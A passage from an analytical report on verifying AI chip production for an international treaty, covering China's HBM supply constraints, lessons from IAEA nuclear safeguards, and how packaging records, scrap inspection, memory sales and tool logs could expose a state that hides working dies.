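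CXMT's HBM plans are much bigger than its output. OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'*, a 2026 Korean article on Huawei and DeepSeek, reports that the company intended to move 20 percent of its DRAM capacity to HBM in 2026. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected its total DRAM capacity to be 257,000 wafers a month. At 640 dies per wafer, eight dies per stack and a 20 percent yield, 20 percent of those wafers would make nearly 10 million stacks a year. Either CXMT started very late or most of the conversion did not happen. By the same arithmetic, 2 million stacks would take only about 4 percent of its wafers.

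Huawei's claim to its own HBM adds another puzzle. OhmyNews lists two types:

- HiBL 1.0 supplies the Ascend 950PR with 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s.
- HiZQ 2.0 supplies the Ascend 950DT with 144 GB at 4 TB/s.

The first is slower than the graphics memory on an RTX 5090, so it would be weak evidence of a Chinese HBM industry. The second is faster than the memory on an H100. Downing points out that Huawei has not said who makes either. Huawei may have designed the stacks and had CXMT or another Chinese company build them. CSIS names XMC as a second HBM maker working with Huawei.

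According to OhmyNews, DeepSeek has announced that it will install 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, which the company scheduled for the last quarter of 2026. Those chips need about 23 million GB of HBM. At 16 GB per stack, as in the H100, that would be 1.4 million stacks, about 70 percent of the 2 million forecast for CXMT. If the chips arrive on time, either CXMT makes far more HBM than outsiders think, Huawei has another source, or some of the stock of foreign HBM remains.

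China also kept receiving foreign HBM after the ban. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues describe a scheme in which CoAsia and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips that had Samsung HBM attached, presumably so that the buyers could remove and reuse the memory. They think it stopped after they exposed it in early 2025. According to IFP, the US rule left a gap because it controlled HBM sold by itself but not HBM already packaged with a processor.

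Definitions caused trouble at the wafer stage too. The 2022 controls covered CXMT's DRAM because of its half-pitch. In 2023 the United States changed how it calculated half-pitch, and the controls no longer covered CXMT's process, although the process itself had not changed. CXMT also renamed the process, from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala suspect that equipment makers lobbied for the new calculation.

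### Whether packaging held China back

Packaging constraints reduced China's output of AI chips but don't seem to have capped it. CSIS lists chip design, advanced logic and HBM, but not packaging, as the most important links in the supply chain that China must build for itself. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues explain their forecasts by the supply of dies and memory. By their figures, about 67,000 Ascend chips a month were packaged in 2025, apparently in China and without TSMC's CoWoS lines.

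Low packaging yield wastes memory, which matters most when memory is scarce. If only 75 percent of 910Cs survive packaging, compared with the 98 percent that TSMC claims for its largest packages, a quarter of the HBM is lost. CXMT's 2 million stacks would then produce about 190,000 working chips instead of 250,000.

The controls were an easy test for packaging, however, because the United States restricted only the newest bonding tools. Nobody tried to deny China every bonder that can place an HBM stack, so the record can't show what such a ban would do. No one seems to publish the capacity of Chinese packaging lines either. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues calculate that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had had HBM for all the available logic dies. That would have required about six times the packaging output of 2025, so packaging might well have become the next limit.

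### How firmly HBM is the limit

Chinese firms needed between two and four years to find some substitutes, already had older bonding tools, and still can't make HBM in volume.

| Layer | What outsiders cut off | Substitute | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | All sales to China, from 2019 | DUV multi-patterning | About 2 years at 7 nm; not yet at scale at 5 nm |
| Logic dies from TSMC | Huawei's orders, from 2020 | Orders through Sophgo, then SMIC's own dies | Under 4 years |
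| Etching and inspection machines | Sales to SMIC's advanced fab, from 2022 | Machines bought by other Chinese fabs | A little over 2 years |
| HBM | Most imports, from December 2024 | Stock, then trial production at CXMT | Stock for about a year; no volume production after almost 2 years |
| Bonding tools | The newest machines | Older machines | No gap on record |

HBM may well be the current limit. SemiAnalysis and the two anonymous sources in the Reuters report think so, and the Chinese government seems to agree. In trade talks in 2025, it asked the United States to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues. It may, however, have asked only for what it thought it could get.

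The conclusion doesn't depend on precise estimates. Suppose SMIC gives a fifth of its 60,000 advanced wafers a month to Ascend dies, at a 20 percent yield. That would make enough dies for about 1.15 million 910Cs a year, which would need 9 million HBM stacks. CXMT would have to make more than four times its forecast HBM output before the supply of logic dies limited production.

It could do that, though, since the plan to use a fifth of its DRAM wafers for HBM would supply roughly the 9 million stacks, even at current yields. The limit has also moved before, from etching and inspection machines at the end of 2024 to memory by September 2025. HBM may stop being the limit in 2027 or 2028, and a treaty that relied on China's present shortage would then lose its main safeguard.

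HBM being the limit is no reason to count DRAM wafers either, because CXMT has plenty of wafers and loses most of its stacks in the later steps. At 60 percent of an H100 each, a Chinese version of the hidden programme would need about 167,000 working 910Cs to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents, which means starting 222,000. Those would take 28,000 logic wafers, 1.8 million HBM stacks and about 110,000 DRAM wafers. That is about 4 percent of SMIC's advanced wafers for 2026 and a similar share of CXMT's DRAM wafers, but nearly 90 percent of the HBM that CXMT was expected to make. A monitor might overlook the missing wafers in either fab, but could hardly overlook the missing stacks. The programme could still avoid that check by using unaccounted-for foreign stacks, since even the low estimate of 2.5 million exceeds the 1.8 million it would need.

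## Packaging records as a check on declared output

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards to verify that countries don't turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons. Its inspectors compare what a state should have with what they can find. Safeguards anchor on the nuclear material and use other records as cross-checks, much as a chip treaty might anchor on wafers and use packaging records. They have been applied for more than half a century, sometimes to states that were cheating, so they offer the best evidence of how such an arrangement fails.

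### Accounting for nuclear material

In the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, material accounting is the fundamental measure, and seals, cameras and other surveillance complement it. Inspectors start with the plutonium or uranium that a plant held at its last inventory, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure. They call a shortfall "material unaccounted for", or MUF.

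The case for anchoring nuclear safeguards on material resembles the case for wafers. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Full safeguards start after mining, once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich (enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need). A chip monitor could likewise ignore blank silicon and begin its accounts at the wafer start.

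Measurement errors limit what these accounts can prove. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisited a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It concerned the Rokkasho plant in Japan, which Japan designed to extract plutonium from spent fuel on a large scale. Miller used this formula:

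smallest reliably detectable loss = 3.29 × measurement error × plutonium processed between inventories

The 3.29 is the sum of two margins of 1.645 standard errors. Inspectors keep false alarms to 5 percent by raising an alarm only when the shortfall exceeds 1.645 standard errors, and a real loss has to be another 1.645 above that threshold to be caught 95 percent of the time. With a 1 percent error, yearly inventories and about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year, the smallest reliably detectable loss is 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. Better instruments or more frequent inventories would reduce that figure.

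Inspectors also found material that nobody could measure well. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until the discrepancy became public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing the equipment. According to press reports that Lyman cites, the Tokai site also held 100 to 150 kg of plutonium in fuel scrap, some of it so impure that measurements were off by 10 to 50 percent. A chip monitor could have similar trouble accounting for a fab's discarded dies.

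Even large losses can go unnoticed for months. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a leak that began in 2004 released a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the building, and staff took eight months to notice. The plant's safeguards staff spotted it first, because their figures for material sent and material received no longer matched. Lyman is a critic of the system and chose cases that show it failing, but in this one a cross-check worked after the safety instruments had failed.

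### Centrifuge parts in Iran

Accurate accounts at declared plants don't reveal hidden plants. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that the IAEA's early system concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although each weapons programme came to light or ended before it produced a bomb. After Iraq came close to building one despite inspections, governments strengthened the system. In most countries, the IAEA now looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere else.

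The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran added records of equipment. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines built around a thin cylinder called a rotor tube. Some designs join several tubes with flexible rings called bellows. Under the deal, Iran declared its production and stock of these parts. Inspectors checked the stock and continuously monitored the workshops and machines that made the parts. A hidden enrichment plant would need thousands of centrifuges, so the parts records gave inspectors some assurance that nobody was equipping one.

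The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped the extra monitoring on 23 February 2021. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) lists what inspectors could no longer establish seven months later:

- how many rotor tubes, bellows and assembled rotors Iran had
- whether it had made parts to replace failed centrifuges
- how many tubes it was making from carbon fibre that inspectors had never monitored

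For a few months, the cameras kept recording under an arrangement that let Iran hold the data. In June 2021 Iran removed four cameras from a centrifuge workshop at Karaj after an incident there. When inspectors saw them in September, one was wrecked and missing its recording unit and storage medium, and another was badly damaged. The IAEA (2021) then reported that Iran had turned its inspectors away from the workshop, so they could not install new cameras or confirm that production had not resumed.

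In June 2022, Iran removed all the equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA concluded that it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and parts Iran had made since then.

The uranium accounts held up better. Inspectors kept visiting the declared enrichment plants and counting the installed centrifuges, and they could estimate Iran's uranium stock, though partly from Iranian figures. That lasted until June 2025, when Israel and later the United States bombed the plants and the inspectors left. The agency calls for urgent action to recover its knowledge of the uranium. Inspectors could measure the uranium again if Iran gave them access, but they can't go back and count centrifuge parts that left a workshop years ago.

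The gap in parts records matters more now. The day before the bombing began, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). With complete records, the agency could at least have put an upper limit on the number of centrifuges available for such a plant.

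Other governments were slow to respond to the loss of monitoring. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* dates the European move to restore UN sanctions to August 2025, four and a half years after Iran ended the extra monitoring. A chip treaty would need a faster response, because a fab could make a large number of dies in even one unmonitored year, and no later inspection could reliably determine how many.

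### How chips differ from uranium

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, which passes through a plant as liquid and powder and is always measured with some error. Dies are separate objects, each with a fixed position on its wafer. Many chipmakers also write an identifying number into each die during testing, so inspectors could follow individual dies from the fab to the finished package.

Chips are harder to find than uranium and plutonium, which are rare and radioactive. Inspectors can wipe surfaces in a building and detect traces of past nuclear work, but a hall that has packaged AI chips would have no comparable residue to distinguish it from one that packaged phone processors.

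Nuclear safeguards also offer a way to decide how often to inspect. The IAEA estimates a "conversion time" for each material, meaning how long a state would need to turn it into bomb parts. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, and the agency traditionally inspected materials with shorter times more often. By the same logic, monitors should check stores of finished dies and HBM stacks more often than unfinished wafers, because a working packaging line could turn the dies and stacks into chips within weeks, while unfinished wafers might need months more in the fab.

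The main uncertainty for a chip monitor is how many dies work. A fab knows this from its own tests, and nobody can confirm the results by looking at a die. A fab that reports good dies as faulty overstates its discards and understates its production, both of which the IAEA's glossary lists among the ways to hide a diversion.

### A five-point lie about yield

For a chip with one processor die, the accounts should satisfy this identity:

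packaged chips = wafer starts × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

Packaging records can serve as a check on declared output if nobody adds to or draws on stocks. A fab takes months to finish a wafer, so monitors would have to compare each month's packages with the wafers the fab started several months earlier, or preferably follow individual batches.

Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers of H100 dies a month and reports a yield of 60 percent when the true yield is 65 percent. Both yields count dies that work with some blocks switched off.

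| | Declared | True |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Whole dies, at 63 per wafer | 630,000 | 630,000 |
| Die yield | 60% | 65% |
| Working dies | 378,000 | 409,500 |
| Finished chips, at 98% packaging yield | 370,000 | 401,000 |

The fab can hide 31,500 working dies a month without falsifying its wafer count. At that rate, it would have enough for the 100,000 H100s of the hidden programme described earlier in a little over three months. One month's hidden dies would supply more than 1,900 of the 16-chip clusters that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites.

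A declared yield that was false by five percentage points would be hard to detect from general knowledge of the process. In the simple yield model, raising defect density from 0.100 to 0.115 per cm² lowers the yield of an H100-sized die from 44 to 39 percent. To detect the difference, a monitor would have to know the fab's defect density to within about a hundredth of a defect per cm², and honest fabs may well vary by that much from month to month.

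By Miller's formula, if the monitor could estimate yield only to within one percentage point, the smallest reliably detectable diversion would be 3.29 × 0.01 × 630,000, or about 20,700 dies a month. The monitor would probably notice if the producer understated yield by five points but could easily miss an understatement of two or three. If the error ran in the same direction all year, almost 250,000 dies could disappear without a reliable alarm. A monitor who estimates yield is in much the same position as the inspectors at Rokkasho, and can avoid the problem by accounting for every die instead.

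### What packaging records add

Packaging records supply a second count of working dies. If the fab declares 378,000 and the packaging line produces 401,000 chips, one of the figures is wrong. The comparison is most useful when different companies keep the two sets of records, as when Amkor packages dies that TSMC made. When TSMC does both jobs, it could alter both sets to agree, and so could a state that controls its own fab and assembly houses.

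The line's memory purchases provide a third count. At five HBM stacks per chip, 378,000 processor dies need 1.89 million stacks, and the 31,500 extra dies would need another 157,500. The three main HBM makers keep their own sales records, which a state falsifying its accounts would usually not control. The numbers of interposers and substrates should also be consistent with the die count.

These counts also help catch a false packaging yield. If the line declared a yield of 93 percent when the true figure was 98 percent, it could hide 18,900 finished chips a month, complete with memory. But inspectors could ask to see the failed packages, and the line would have to account for about 26,500 when only about 7,600 had failed.

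Packaging records can also show when a maker is using up old stocks. Suppose the fab in the example halved its wafer starts but the packaging line kept producing at the same rate. Once the fab had finished the wafers it started before the cut, the line would need 189,000 dies a month from somewhere else. A monitor with such records from China could have estimated how much of Huawei's stock of TSMC dies remained, which it could not have done from a count of Chinese wafer starts.

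Packaging is also where inspectors can best tell that a die belongs to an AI chip. At the fab, they have to infer a die's purpose from its size, circuit pattern or design files, whereas at packaging they can see it joined to HBM, which goes almost entirely into AI chips. They can also see how many processor dies share the package, which matters for chips like the Ascend 910C that combine two. The final test then measures how fast the chip runs.

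Counting H100-equivalents requires that information. The 28 working dies on a typical wafer count as 28 H100-equivalents as server modules but only about 22 as the slower plug-in cards. The MIRI draft also limits a cluster's total memory, which depends on the memory the packaging line attaches. An inspector at the fab can't verify either figure with certainty.

Chips that keep a model in on-chip memory, and graphics cards with ordinary graphics memory, are packaged without HBM. For these, inspectors would have to rely on the circuit pattern and the final test.

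### When the hidden dies go elsewhere

All of these checks assume that the hidden dies reach a declared packaging line. If the fab instead sends the 31,500 hidden dies to a hidden line, the declared line receives the 378,000 declared dies, uses 1.89 million HBM stacks and ships about 370,000 chips. These figures are consistent, so the monitor would confirm a false yield.

| How a state cheats | Wafer-start records | Declared packaging records | What could reveal it |
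|---|---|---|---|
| Understates die yield and uses the declared packaging line | Agree with the declaration | More chips and HBM than the declared dies allow | The packaging records |
| Understates die yield and uses a hidden packaging line | Agree | Agree | Scrap inspection, HBM sales |
| Hides some wafer starts at a declared fab and uses a hidden packaging line | Understate output | Agree | Scanner logs, HBM sales |
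| Packages old dies on the declared line | Agree | More chips than recent wafers allow | The packaging records |
| Packages old dies on a hidden line | Agree | Agree | Inventory on the first day, HBM sales |
| Understates packaging yield on the declared line | Agree | Agree with each other | Inspection of failed packages |

A hidden packaging line could be small. Placing one processor and five finished memory stacks on each of 31,500 interposers a month takes 189,000 placements. One bonding tool that takes ten seconds per placement and runs 90 percent of the time, as before, could do that in about 24 days. A state that also had to stack its own memory would need about five more tools. The state could use an older packaging method, so it would not need a copy of TSMC's CoWoS plant.

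The availability of substitutes therefore weakens packaging as a cross-check as well as an anchor, but it does more harm to an anchor, because a hidden packaging line would defeat the scheme's main source of proof. If wafers were the anchor, the hidden line would defeat only the packaging comparison. The monitor would still know that 630,000 dies came off the declared wafers, and the fab would have to explain what happened to each of them.

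### Inspecting the scrap

The fab in the example claims that 252,000 of its dies fail each month, though 31,500 of these work. If the working dies are still among the rejects, they make up an eighth of the pile, and an inspector who retested 23 rejects at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the fab understated its yield by only half a percentage point, the inspector would need to test about 240 rejects for the same chance. Both samples are small for a fab that tests every die.

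A careful cheat would already have removed the good dies, leaving the pile 31,500 dies short, which inspectors could find by counting. To fill the gap, the fab would need convincing rejects, much as a state might replace stolen fuel assemblies with dummies. Dies with the right design and unused identifying numbers would have to come from extra wafers, about 1,400 a month if 35 percent of dies fail, and those wafers would leave traces in the scanner logs. Scrap inspection is therefore most valuable alongside wafer monitoring, because each makes the other harder to cheat.

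The test is a weak point because the fab usually decides what a die must do to pass, and it could set the limits so strictly that good dies fail. Inspectors would need their own test equipment or control over the settings, and chip designers would probably resist either.

A secret programme could also use dies that a fab truthfully declares as scrap. The H100 yields calculated earlier were 44 percent for flawless dies and about two-thirds when dies with faulty blocks switched off are included. At those yields, a fab that processed 10,000 wafers a month and discarded every imperfect die would throw away about 140,000 partly working dies a month. Sampling can't solve this problem because the declaration would be true. The monitor would have to watch the fab crush its rejects or keep them in sealed storage.

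Inspectors would also have to work wherever wafers are cut. Fabs often ship whole wafers to an outside assembly house along with a map of the bad dies. The assembly house then has the bad dies, and the fab's records can't show what happened to them.

Video could save inspectors from attending every destruction, but a dishonest operator could stage the footage. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, raises the same problem for remote checks on exported chips, warning that AI could generate a false video feed, and suggests using cheaper remote methods first and sending people when something looks wrong. For scrap, occasional unannounced visits would probably have to supplement the cameras, because the inspected state often controls the site where they are installed, as at Karaj, where a recording unit went missing.

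### Memory sales, teardowns and tool logs

Matching HBM sales against use is the best check on a hidden packaging line that needs HBM. The line would need 157,500 stacks a month, which is only a percent or two of world output, so a monitor would not notice it in the total. The monitor might detect it by comparing deliveries to each customer with the stacks in that customer's finished chips, failed packages and inventory.

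The match has to cover existing stockpiles as well. China's unaccounted-for foreign HBM stacks, 2.5 million on the low estimate given earlier, would supply the hidden line for sixteen months. A state with its own HBM maker could also hide some of that maker's output, and a programme that used slower memory instead of HBM would leave nothing to match.

Inspectors could also X-ray or open a random sample of finished packages and compare the processor and memory with the registered design. This could expose a fast chip sold as a slow one, or an AI processor declared as a network chip. If 1 percent of packages were mislabelled, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. At the MIRI draft's price of about $31,000 per H100, destroying 300 chips would cost over $9 million, close to the €9.2 million that the IAEA estimated in 2021 for a year of its additional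 work in Iran. X-rays would be much cheaper, but neither method can find packages that never enter the declared stock.

Tool logs offer another check on yield, because testers often stop at the first serious fault. Suppose a working die takes 60 seconds to test and a faulty one takes 10. Testing the 630,000 dies would take 7,000 hours at the declared yield of 60 percent, but about 7,440 hours at the true yield of 65 percent. These times are invented, and some fabs run the full test on every die, but a 6 percent mismatch would give inspectors a reason to ask for the test results. Bonding tools log placements, so a monitor could also see whether a declared line had assembled more packages than it reported.

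The fab could falsify these logs, so inspectors would need a way to confirm that they came from the machine unaltered. The IAEA authenticates data from its own instruments and fits them with seals that show tampering. Adding these protections to machines that a chipmaker owns and its supplier services would be harder. Whistleblowers and staff interviews could fill some of the gap, since reporting a false yield would require engineers who know both the real figure and the reported one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists chip production among the matters that these two methods can verify.

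No one has published a trial of any of these checks in a chip factory, so their detection rates are calculated from assumptions. The sampling figures assume that samples are chosen at random and that the test is reliable, and a state would try to interfere with both.

### The US foundry rule

One existing regulation uses packaging to help identify AI chips. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a foundry due diligence rule in response to Huawei's purchases of TSMC dies through intermediaries. The rule covers logic chips made at 16/14 nm or finer. According to CSIS, a fab or assembly house that wants to export such a chip without a licence must show that the chip falls below the limits for controlled AI chips.

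The evidence is a signed statement, or attestation, of the chip's performance. It can come from a chip designer that the department trusts, an approved assembly house, or the fab itself if it does the packaging. This makes technical sense because whoever assembles the package knows how many dies it contains and whether it has HBM. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the seller, who may be unable to export even an ordinary chip if no trusted party vouches for it.

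Designers based in Taiwan or a close US ally can qualify if their headquarters aren't in China. Chinese designers can't, and CSIS found no Chinese assembly house on the approved list. It advises Chinese designers to have an approved assembly house outside China provide the attestation. TSMC reportedly went further and stopped shipping orders packaged in Chinese facilities, even facilities owned by approved companies. Fabs must also collect information about their customers and report it to the department.

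The foundry rule appears to remain in force. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a companion measure on exports of finished chips, but left the foundry rule in place. The House Select Committee on the CCP described the foundry rule's transistor limits as current in 2026. Under the original timetable, trusted designers had to apply for formal approval after 13 April 2026, and the fabs' initial reporting period ran until the same date. CSIS wrote before that deadline, and the department could have changed it since.

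Designers can keep chips just below the transistor limits, as the committee warned. The department also has limited means to check what companies attest. In July 2026, Avellar described the department's budget as small and its technology as outdated, and doubted that the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough. Independent auditors could help, but the United States has no system for accrediting them.

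Attestations would face a more basic problem under a treaty, because the likely cheat is a government that can instruct its own fab, designer and assembly house to sign the same false statement. The US rule mainly protects an honest fab from a dishonest customer, as when Sophgo ordered dies from TSMC for Huawei. Monitors could still borrow part of the rule by requiring fabs to ship AI dies only to registered packaging lines and each line to confirm the identifying numbers it received. A mismatch would point to a possible loss, like the difference that revealed the leak at Thorp. But this check would cover only dies that the fab declared as working, so monitors would still need to inspect the scrap.
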